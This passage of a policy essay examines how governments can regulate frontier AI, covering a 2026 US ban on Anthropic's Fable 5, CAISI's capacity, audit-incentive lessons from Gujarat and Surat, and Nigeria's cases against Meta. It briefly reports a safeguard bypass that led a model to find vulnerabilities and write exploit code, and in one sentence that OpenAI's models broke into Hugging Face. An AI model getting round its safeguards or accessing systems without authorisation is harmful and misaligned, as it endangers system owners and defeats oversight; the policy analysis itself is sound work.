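In May 2026 the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. Meanwhile the White House was drafting an executive order on access to frontier models. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves American medicines.

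President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted. The government would have access for up to 30 days before the developer released the model to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised compulsory licensing. Just Security argued that the president couldn't have created such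 a system without a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

The administration soon found a basis in export law. Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

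On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it limited the release to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days, and users began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

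Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. OpenAI was formally free to refuse, but it had just seen what the government could do to a competitor. The events match several steps of licensing. OpenAI showed officials its model before release, which resembles an application, and the government later approved it. Anthropic faced a withdrawal and then a reinstatement. But there was no public standard for these decisions. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner was still asking in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

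### What the government tested

The ban followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and produced code showing how to exploit one. The report was technical evidence, but it came from a company and didn't establish how much the bypass would help an attacker. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. The classified test that the president had ordered ten days earlier wasn't due until August.

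CAISI appears to have tested the model a few days before the ban, and its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these evaluations had little influence and that CAISI had only a minor role in the decisions on both companies. It attributes the outcome to a struggle among people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, when the model was no longer available.

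Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of "no hiring of experts" and a "vibes-based system" for approvals, PYMNTS reported. His complaint about hiring was too harsh, since CAISI's staff were reputed to be among the strongest technical people in Washington and included Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. The problem was that no official or company was legally required to listen to them.

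More testing followed during the suspension. Anthropic trained an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department acted.

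CAISI has not published its own account of the dispute. According to Transformer, the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments in June. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking two White House officials to allow the research to be published. The halt may not have covered every assessment, since NIST lists one of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The public has to rely mainly on the companies and anonymous officials for information about the American models at the centre of the dispute.

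### CAISI's money and leadership

CAISI had about $15 million for the 2026 budget year. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only the $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer uses the larger figure and says the British institute has almost six times as much money. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

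IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 43 people, close to the size of the team that assesses frontier models for the EU. The real number is probably lower, because CAISI also has to buy computing power. IFP thinks a minimal centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year, while one able to do everything the administration has asked of CAISI would need $84 million. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million for running the tests and following developments in the field.

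The president's budget request for 2027 included $27 million for CAISI, a figure officials set before Mythos appeared. A House bill would provide $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. According to FedScoop, Representative Jay Obernolte of California proposed an amendment to provide $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

A larger budget would probably not have changed the decision of 12 June, since CAISI had already tested the model and officials seem to have given its work little attention. A larger budget might, however, have given them more reason to listen. In the documents accompanying their new models, Anthropic and OpenAI both listed vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none that CAISI had found.

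Unstable leadership hasn't helped either. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. His successor, Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. By autumn the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. By November its officials had reportedly been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre influence and money, while critics fear the White House will soften its findings, and both could be right.

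### When to stop a model and when to relent

The Commerce Department could stop Fable 5 without understanding it, because it had an existing law to use and the company was within reach of American courts. The model was offline the same day. Measured by the ability to stop a model, the United States has more leverage over frontier developers than any other government discussed so far, including the EU, and none of that leverage comes from CAISI.

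Knowing whether to stop the model was harder, because that depended on how much the bypass added to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. These models included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which an order to Anthropic would not cover. Officials should treat such results with caution, because Anthropic was losing money every day that its model stayed offline. But a small team of competent security testers could probably have repeated the comparison within days, since the other models already existed. The government needed much less than full frontier technical skill for this, but it did need the results to reach the people making the decision.

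One reasonable defence of the ban is that a government that hears of a possible danger three days after a release may prefer to stop the model first and investigate afterwards, particularly if a mistake could let criminals attack hospitals or banks. Conner, a critic of the administration, accepts that the ban may have been legitimate. The harm done by such caution depends on how quickly officials can find out whether they were right. Skilled testers help them lift a mistaken ban sooner and give them a reason to keep a justified one.

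The decision to lift the controls is just as hard to interpret. The new classifier gave the government a technical reason, but Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier or the pressure mattered more. They know even less about why GPT-5.6 became acceptable for general release twelve days after officials asked OpenAI to hold it back.

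### Capture, delay and arbitrary decisions

One long-standing objection to licensing is that large companies will capture it. *Position* warns that approval before release can create barriers that favour established firms. Anderljung and colleagues try to limit this by requiring licences only above a threshold of risk and by subsidising small applicants. This helps with the cost of applying, but a regulator short of experts can still become dependent on the large companies for expertise. On 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to have its own engineers work beside government testers and to give the government a significant amount of computing power. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it had also begun drafting a scale for rating how serious a bypass is. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack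 it enables, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

These criteria are sensible, and applying the first of them in June might have avoided some trouble. Anthropic is also right that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. But a regulator that borrows its standard, its computers and some of its expertise from the companies it supervises will find it hard to disagree with them. This risk is smaller if public money pays for the core staff, as IFP recommends, and industry contributes only extras.

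Capture can also happen in reverse, when politicians use licences to control companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a government that controls whether a developer can earn revenue can extract concessions, including on what its models may output. Conner, at a think tank on the left, has much the same fear, and imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to new models while excluding the Democrats. The Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, which made it harder to believe that the ban was only about security.

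The argument against delay is that foreign rivals won't wait. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and hand Chinese competitors a victory. A delay also achieves little if users can get similar abilities elsewhere, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) considers the ban unsustainable for this reason. Supporters of early access can reply that the time is useful if defenders get the model first and repair their software before criminals can use it, which the June order allows. The delays of 2026 were also short, at 18 days for Fable 5 and 12 for GPT-5.6, but a queue of applications at an agency with about 40 specialists could easily take longer.

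The critics have the stronger argument about arbitrary decisions in 2026, but many of them conclude that the country needs a proper law. Anthropic itself asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, judicial review and a possible override by Congress. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether a model counts as speech.

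Such safeguards would make it harder to punish a company for its politics, but they would also increase the government's need for technical skill. In June the Commerce Department could act on a report from Amazon without publishing any reasoning. If a judge could demand the reasons within days, the department would need testers who could explain what the model did, how its behavior differed from other models' and why a lesser remedy would fail. Without such testers, the government would have to allow the model unless the judge took the government's word.

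## Outside auditors: plans for AI and pollution experiments in Gujarat

A government that can't recruit enough testers can make companies hire outside auditors, usually at the companies' expense. Rich countries already have a market for this work. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a 2024 British government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems deserve trust and telling others the result.

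The idea appeals most where the state is short of specialists. Dias considers private auditors essential because many public agencies in developing countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate AI themselves, though their independence can make governments good evaluators. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, the policy brief in which Dias makes this case, was published by the non-profit Partnership on AI in February 2026. It draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and covers AI in general rather than frontier models.

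### Five jobs that stay with the state

An auditor can't pass or fail a model without written criteria. Dias suggests that poorer countries start from international standards and adapt them to local languages and laws. One candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage the risks of AI. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that a certificate under this standard covers a company's procedures and paperwork, so it is poor evidence of how any particular system behaves.

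The state, or a body it trusts, also has to decide who may work as an auditor. One practitioner told Dias that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the staff and funding to take on AI. Strict entry rules can exclude local auditors, who often have unconventional careers and struggle to get internationally recognised credentials.

Private auditors need access to the model and its training data but have no power to demand it. The state has to require access by law or make it a condition of something the developer wants.

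Officials also have to check at least some of the auditors' work, since an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Finally, they have to act on bad reports. New York City's audit rule for hiring tools has been weak on this last step. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5 percent of the employers it covers published an audit, and that those that published one announced acceptable results.

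A regulator needs little frontier technical skill to accredit auditors and punish companies, but a good deal to write a standard for frontier models or check an auditor's judgement. Dias proposes that countries that can't run technical tests start with companies' internal practices and auditors' professional expertise. This is realistic for a small agency, although a company with orderly procedures can still release a dangerous model.

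### Six companies and a hiring deadline

The most prominent plan for auditing frontier developers is American. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House with four commitments but no dates. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

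*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's models did this when they broke into Hugging Face.

| Job | Dias's recommendation | White House timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Governments adopt rules, norms or standards | Companies have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
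| Accredit auditors | National accreditation bodies do it | No dated commitment |
| Secure access | Developers should grant it | No dated commitment |
| Check the auditors' work | Governments oversee them | No dated commitment |
| Act on the findings | Depends on national rules | Board committees review compliance, if possible by 31 January 2027 |

The American timetable requires almost no technical skill from the government, but only because it leaves most of the state's jobs undone or gives them to the companies. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, a month before the standards were due. An early start could be useful if the auditor points out gaps in the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write those standards will later be judging its own work.

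The companies are also to "hire" their auditors, which suggests that each will choose and pay its own. Most auditing works this way, from company accounts to food safety, and the government could still add checks later. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that this arrangement can make an audit system fail completely even when the auditors are competent.

### Fewer than twenty published audits

Outside rich countries, AI audits are so rare that their quality is hard to assess. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Under a strict definition, the count was ten to fifteen. They found no fully published audit from sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's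 public sector alone.

Both authors work for Eticas, which has a non-profit foundation and a commercial arm that sells audits. Eticas did many of the audits in the count, and the count may have missed audits by others, though it would have to have missed a great many to change the overall result. The audited systems are mostly narrow tools for hospitals, ministries and the police, so the count is better evidence of what happens to audits than of whether anyone could audit a frontier model.

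The best-documented case is Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient's condition is likely to worsen. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned Eticas to audit it and published the results in full. Eticas believes this is the only commissioned audit in Latin America to be published in full. The auditors examined 2,874 records from one hospital, supplied by the developer. Among patients aged 18 to 39 whom the system predicted would die in hospital, 68 percent of the men did, but only 39 percent of the women. The system was also more likely to miss young women who were in danger. The auditors recommended warning hospitals about this and recalibrating the system.

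Eticas finished two other audits that the institutions responsible never released. One covered an unnamed Latin American country's national system, which uses 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. Its headline score for ranking children by risk was 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, it missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its training data contained none. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020 and still doesn't know whether anyone followed its recommendations. The other unreleased audit examined how a national employment service matched job seekers to vacancies.

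Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records about the same person and can affect who receives welfare. It was refused access, and published its method and its human rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, two civil society groups went to court, and judges ordered technical examinations of the city's facial recognition system for catching fugitives. The examinations revealed that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list of fugitives. The court declared the system unconstitutional. A shortage of engineers had little to do with any of these obstacles to access or publication.

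### Money or skill?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the gap stems from a lack of funding rather than a lack of capacity. In their view, skilled auditors appear once somebody pays for audits, which nobody currently has to do. They compare AI with finance, where American securities laws of the 1930s created the modern audit profession almost from nothing. They want development banks and charities to require independent evaluation of the AI they fund.

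Their best evidence is thirteen lighter assessments that Eticas carried out with GIZ, the German development agency, in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The systems included a chatbot for Kenyan government services, a tool for estimating coffee yields in Uganda and a landslide warning system in Rwanda. Small teams did the work on modest budgets and found something to fix every time. The developers generally cooperated, although they got no certificate, contract or funding for it.

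These projects show that money can buy useful scrutiny of ordinary AI systems in poorer countries. They are weaker evidence that funding creates new skill. Eticas says it can do the work cheaply because it has already done several hundred audits and assessments, so the funders were paying for skill that already existed. The firm would also gain if the funders required more audits.

Money would relieve some of the shortages Dias describes faster than others, and computing power is the easiest to buy. Testing 30 models with HELM, a well-known set of tests from Stanford, cost about $38,000 in access fees for the closed models and took 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. A ministry could afford that, even if a university in a poor country could not. But HELM measures qualities such as accuracy, bias and toxicity, and searching a frontier model for dangerous abilities takes much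 more expert labour.

Adapting tests to a country takes longer. Researchers measuring bias in India found that a standard American test did not cover caste. Before their experiments could begin, they had to check the test's questions by hand, have people judge whether each one made sense locally, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and design new measures.

Skilled staff take the longest to develop. Dias reports that relevant courses are scarce and expensive in many developing countries and that skilled graduates often leave for better pay abroad, so auditors trained with a grant might end up working in London or San Francisco. Public budgets are also small. India and Brazil initially set aside about $2 million and $7 million, respectively, for trust and safety, compared with $36.5 million for Canada's AI safety institute in 2025. Eticas would call this a funding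 shortage, but even a government that doubled its budget would wait years for experienced staff.

One of Dias's interviewees supports the Eticas view. This practitioner says that in poorer countries, mainly companies with international clients pay for AI assurance, and they do so because of rules in rich countries, such as the EU's AI Act. EU rules therefore seem to have created some supply of AI assurance outside the EU.

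The claim is weakest for the state itself. Later in the same paper, Galdon Clavell and Magaard call state capacity "the binding constraint". A landslide model is useful only if officials can get the warning to a village and move people out, and in several projects the most important faults were in institutions that lacked the staff or mandate to respond. Funders can pay a foreign firm to examine a system within months, but they can't buy a regulator that acts on the report. The two positions are consistent if the first is about auditors and the second is about what happens after the audit.

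### Gujarat's audit market

If capacity to audit follows demand, honest audits should follow too, provided that the buyers want honesty. The buyers didn't want it in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India whose Pollution Control Board had about 20,000 plants to supervise. In 1996 the state's High Court, concerned that inspections weren't working, ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the smoke and waste water, and sent a report to the board.

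Gujarat had set a standard, accredited auditors and given them access, under rules that looked strict. But it hardly checked the auditors' work, and since officials assumed the reports were unreliable, they rarely acted on them. Under the rules, auditors worked in teams of four, with degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could strike off dishonest auditors, and it could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity.

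Audit prices gave officials good reason to doubt the reports. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. Several of the most reputable auditors had scaled back or closed their audit business because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

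*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial of a different system, which the same team worked on with the board. The trial ran through 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers changed four things at once.

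| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | The plant negotiated a price and paid | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks | Almost none | Independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the auditors' visits, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earned 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

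The repeat visits, called back-checks, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Near the end of the trial, the engineers also made secret back-checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could tell how often auditors there had lied.

Auditors lied often under the old system, when 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. The false readings tended to be just below the limit, where they wouldn't attract attention. For particulates, the fine dust in smoke, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks.

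Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report compliance falsely. Many of them worked under both systems at the same time, and the researchers found that these auditors reported more truthfully when the plant couldn't choose, pay or drop them. Their training and instruments were the same under both systems, so Gujarat's false reports came mainly from bad incentives, and better-qualified auditors would probably not have prevented them.

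Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that lets researchers combine different pollutants. J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial, reports a 28 percent cut in emissions in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. Many plants still broke the law, and average particulate levels in the reformed group remained above the limit.

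The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. A comparison between the two years suggests that the accuracy bonus helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Each year, roughly 30 percent of plants in both groups submitted no audit, and most of them weren't punished.

But the reform was cheap. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $400 a year per plant for proper audits and $180 for back-checks, and noted that the board could assign auditors at random with a spreadsheet. Gujarat reformed its audit system in January 2015 in response to their research. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, credits unusual local conditions. Courts had long overseen pollution control in the state, citizens campaigned on it, and even the industry and the auditors agreed that the old system didn't work. A regulator may find the same reform much harder to introduce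 where companies like their auditors.

### More inspections without more penalties

Duflo and colleagues also tested whether more visits by the state itself would help. They hired recently retired engineers and scientists from the board to inspect a random half of 961 plants more often. Those plants averaged 3.14 inspections a year, against 1.39 for the others. The board sent them more than twice as many formal violation notices and nearly twice as many threats of closure. But it didn't impose significantly more of the penalties that cost a plant money, such as closure, disconnection or an order to install equipment.

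In the preliminary results of 2013, pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, half the effect of the audit reform. The margin of error was wide enough to include both no effect and one as large as the audit reform's, so it remains unclear whether the inspections worked, or whether they worked less well than honest audits. The result does fit the formula for deterrence, because the extra visits made the board more likely to notice a breach but hardly changed what happened next. The researchers suggest that the board may already have known which plants were worst, and that most of the other offenders weren't polluting enough for a serious penalty.

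### Monitors and deposits in Surat

Three of the four economists later helped the board design a system with automatic penalties. In *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2025) studied 318 large coal-burning plants in and around Surat. All had to install monitors that continuously measured particulates from their chimneys. The researchers had already found in a separate randomised trial that the monitors alone had no effect on pollution. The law allowed the board to punish a plant only on the basis of samples taken in person, so officials could use the monitors to decide where to send inspectors but not to prove a case.

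In 2019 the board moved 162 of the plants, chosen at random, into a market for pollution permits. Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particulates. The board gave away 80 percent of the permits, auctioned the rest and let plants trade. After each period of four to six weeks, it compared a plant's permits with its measured emissions and charged 200 rupees for every kilogram the permits didn't cover. If a monitor stopped sending data, the board replaced the missing readings with an estimate that rose as the gaps grew, so a plant couldn't save money by unplugging its monitor.

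Before the market opened, each plant had to pay the board a deposit against fines, which was 200,000 rupees for most plants. The board took any fine out of the deposit, and the plant had to top it up. At a fine of 200 rupees a kilogram, the deposit covered an excess of one tonne, about the average plant's monthly share of the final cap on emissions. In the formula for deterrence, this brings P(collect) close to 1. Unlike Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the regulator doesn't have to find the company's money or wait for an appeal before getting paid.

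Plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time, while only 66 percent of plants had met the old standard before the market began. These figures measure compliance with different rules, so a comparison with plants left outside the market is more informative. Relative to those plants, emissions fell by 20 to 30 percent. The market also reduced the cost of reaching a given level of emissions by an estimated 11 percent. In the first period, the board fined a couple of plants that hadn't bought enough permits, which probably helped convince the others to buy enough.

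Surat's success took sustained effort. The board worked with the researchers for about ten years, and India had to write technical standards for the monitors before the market could open. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) warns that other states' pollution boards may lack the capacity to copy it. Even so, *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat is setting up a second market in Ahmedabad and that neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

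### From chimneys to models

The rules on choosing and paying auditors should carry over to AI fairly well, because companies want a friendly report whatever the auditor measures. The six companies in the White House accord could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign their auditors and set the fees. An administrator could do this without expertise in machine learning. Random assignment does need several qualified auditors. More volunteered in Gujarat than the trial could use, but very few organisations can examine a frontier model. Still, even with three auditors, having an official assign them stops a company from dismissing the strictest one.

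Back-checks are harder to copy for AI. An engineer can take an air sample from a chimney in 30 to 45 minutes, and the law sets a limit to compare it with. Such a direct check is unusual even in ordinary auditing. J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* notes that researchers generally can't observe how truthful auditors are in other settings.

Parts of an AI audit can be rechecked in much the same way. A second team can rerun a sample of the tests on the same version of the model and compare the results with the auditor's records. That would catch an auditor who never ran the tests, which is close to what some auditors in Gujarat seem to have done. The rule would have to require developers to keep that exact version available. Repeated runs can also differ somewhat even when everyone is honest.

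But the most important findings about a frontier model are often judgements. An auditor may conclude that the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous ability, or that the safeguards will hold against a determined attacker. A second team of experts may disagree even if both teams are honest and careful, and their check could take as long as the original audit. A bonus for accuracy would then be risky, because it would reward auditors for predicting what the checkers think.

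One way around this is to test the auditors on a model whose faults the regulator already knows. Duflo and colleagues discuss a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They thought it impractical for pollution, because the regulator would have to ask plants to pollute more. It seems more practical for AI, where a regulator could train a hidden fault into an open-weight model and see which auditors found it. Designing the fault would take real technical skill, but one capable institute could do it for many countries. The method has limits, because auditors may work harder if they recognise the exercise, and an artificial fault may be easier to find than a natural one.

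The small number of AI companies is another difficulty. The researchers in Gujarat could see that something was wrong because hundreds of readings clustered just below the limit. Six companies with one audit each won't produce a pattern like that, so an official would have to look closely at each report. But with so few companies, a regulator could have every audit checked instead of one in five.

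In Surat, better information from the monitors changed nothing until the law let the board use it to impose a penalty. An AI audit could also have no effect if the report stays with the company, or if officials can read it but can't rely on it in a case against the developer. Gujarat's board could also close a plant or cut off its power, so the closest parallel in most countries would be auditing the local banks and hospitals that use a foreign model.

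Deposits would help with those local firms too, and perhaps with some foreign developers. A government could demand the money before a product goes on sale, so a company disputing a fine would have to sue to get it back. A developer that earns little in a small country might leave rather than pay, and officials could seize deposits to punish critics or raise money. Such abuse was less of a danger in Surat because the fine followed a published formula and a meter measured the pollution in kilograms. Few harms from AI can be measured so easily. A deposit would therefore work better for duties that an official can easily verify, such as submitting an audit on time or reporting an incident within a set number of days, than for a general duty to make a model safe.

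## Nigeria's two cases against Meta

Unlike the pollution board in Surat, which held each plant's money before anyone broke a rule, Nigerian regulators have had to pursue a foreign company for payment afterwards. Two agencies investigated Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and ordered it to pay a total of $252.8 million. They were the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which polices monopolies and unfair treatment of customers, and the Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC). A Nigerian regulator of frontier AI would face a similarly rich and distant opponent, although neither case concerned a frontier model.

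| | FCCPC | NDPC |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | WhatsApp's 2021 privacy policy | Use of personal data, mainly for advertising |
| Investigation | 38 months, from May 2021 | 17 months, from September 2023 |
| Penalty | $220 million, July 2024 | $32.8 million, February 2025 |
| Challenge | Tribunal dismissed Meta's appeal, April 2025 | Parties settled before a ruling, October 2025 |
| Conduct orders | All but one upheld | All set aside |
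| Payment | Meta negotiating in September 2026 | Disputed |

### How the FCCPC won

In January 2021 WhatsApp told users around the world to accept a new privacy policy or lose access to the app. The policy covered the sharing of their information with Meta's other companies. The FCCPC took up the matter in May and sent Meta its initial findings in June. Over the next three years it exchanged letters with Meta's lawyers, met them, and gave them extra time for a fuller answer. Meta offered a package of remedies in April 2024, which the FCCPC rejected as inadequate, according to *Nigerian Meta decision*, an analysis by the free-expression campaign group ARTICLE 19. The FCCPC imposed the fine in July.

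This patience helped on appeal, where Meta complained that it hadn't had a fair hearing. The Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal found that the agency had given the company ample opportunity to respond. The FCCPC (2025) reported that the tribunal also confirmed the agency's power to act on privacy and set aside only Order 7, for lack of a sufficient legal basis. The tribunal gave Meta 60 days to pay the $220 million, plus $35,000 for the cost of the investigation. The case was evidently cheap to build. The $35,000 is a tenth of what IFP thinks one technical employee costs the American government in a year, though it may well leave out salaries.

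### What the investigators needed to know

Most of the evidence in the FCCPC's *Investigative Report of the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission* (2023), produced jointly with the NDPC, is text that anyone could read.

| Finding | Main evidence | Skill required |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp pressured users to accept the policy | Its own notices, and screenshots of a prompt that filled most of the screen | Careful reading |
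| Nigerians had weaker rights than Europeans | The two published policies | Legal |
| Meta supplied an altered copy of an old policy | Copies in the Internet Archive | Basic web research |
| WhatsApp collected more data than it needed | Another agency's analysis of the data collected | Some technical skill |
| Meta sent data abroad without approval | Meta's answer to a letter | Legal |
| WhatsApp dominated the market | A national survey | Economic |

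Much of the case rested on comparing the policy that covered Nigeria with the European one. The word "consent" appeared once in the first and ten times in the second. Europeans could withdraw consent in the app's settings, while Nigerians had to delete their accounts. Nigeria had modelled its data protection regulation closely on the EU's, so the FCCPC asked why Nigerians got weaker terms. Meta answered that a different subsidiary served Europe and that the legal environments differed, but it didn't identify any difference that would justify those terms. It had also blocked visitors in Nigeria from opening the European policy, so the investigators needed outside tools to get a copy.

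European regulators had made the comparison easier. *What Nigeria's Challenge to WhatsApp's Data Policy Means for Global Majority Countries* (Obia, 2025) recounts that Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million and that the company then rewrote its policy in November 2021, but only for Europe and the United Kingdom. The rewritten policy showed the Nigerian officials what a better one would look like, so they didn't have to work that out themselves.

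The altered document was just as easy to understand. Meta gave the FCCPC what it described as its 2019 policy. Archived web pages showed that someone had edited the online version between 12 and 16 January 2021, after the new policy had replaced it. The edit removed a clause that let existing users refuse to share account information with Facebook. Meta admitted supplying a modified version but called the change insubstantial because only people who joined before a 2016 update had been given that choice. The FCCPC concluded that Meta had knowingly and recklessly misled it.

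The FCCPC needed more technical help with the claim about excessive data, and got it from the National Information Technology Development Agency, another government body. WhatsApp collected 44 kinds of metadata (information about users and their messages, but not the messages' content), while the rival apps Signal and Telegram each collected four. The FCCPC asked Meta to list everything it collected and explain why, and Meta replied in general terms that all of it was necessary. The FCCPC then treated the points Meta hadn't answered as established, under section 32(3) of Nigeria's competition law.

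This is technically the weakest of the findings. Two other apps manage with four kinds of metadata, but that doesn't prove WhatsApp could, since it may use some of the rest to stop spam or fraud. In a statement carried by Leadership, a Nigerian newspaper, WhatsApp said that it relied on limited data to run the service and "keep users safe". The investigators don't appear to have examined the app's code to check this. They didn't need to, because the law required Meta to justify its own practices. An AI law could require the same of developers, although a frontier developer would probably answer in far more detail than Meta did.

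### Fifteen months after the deadline

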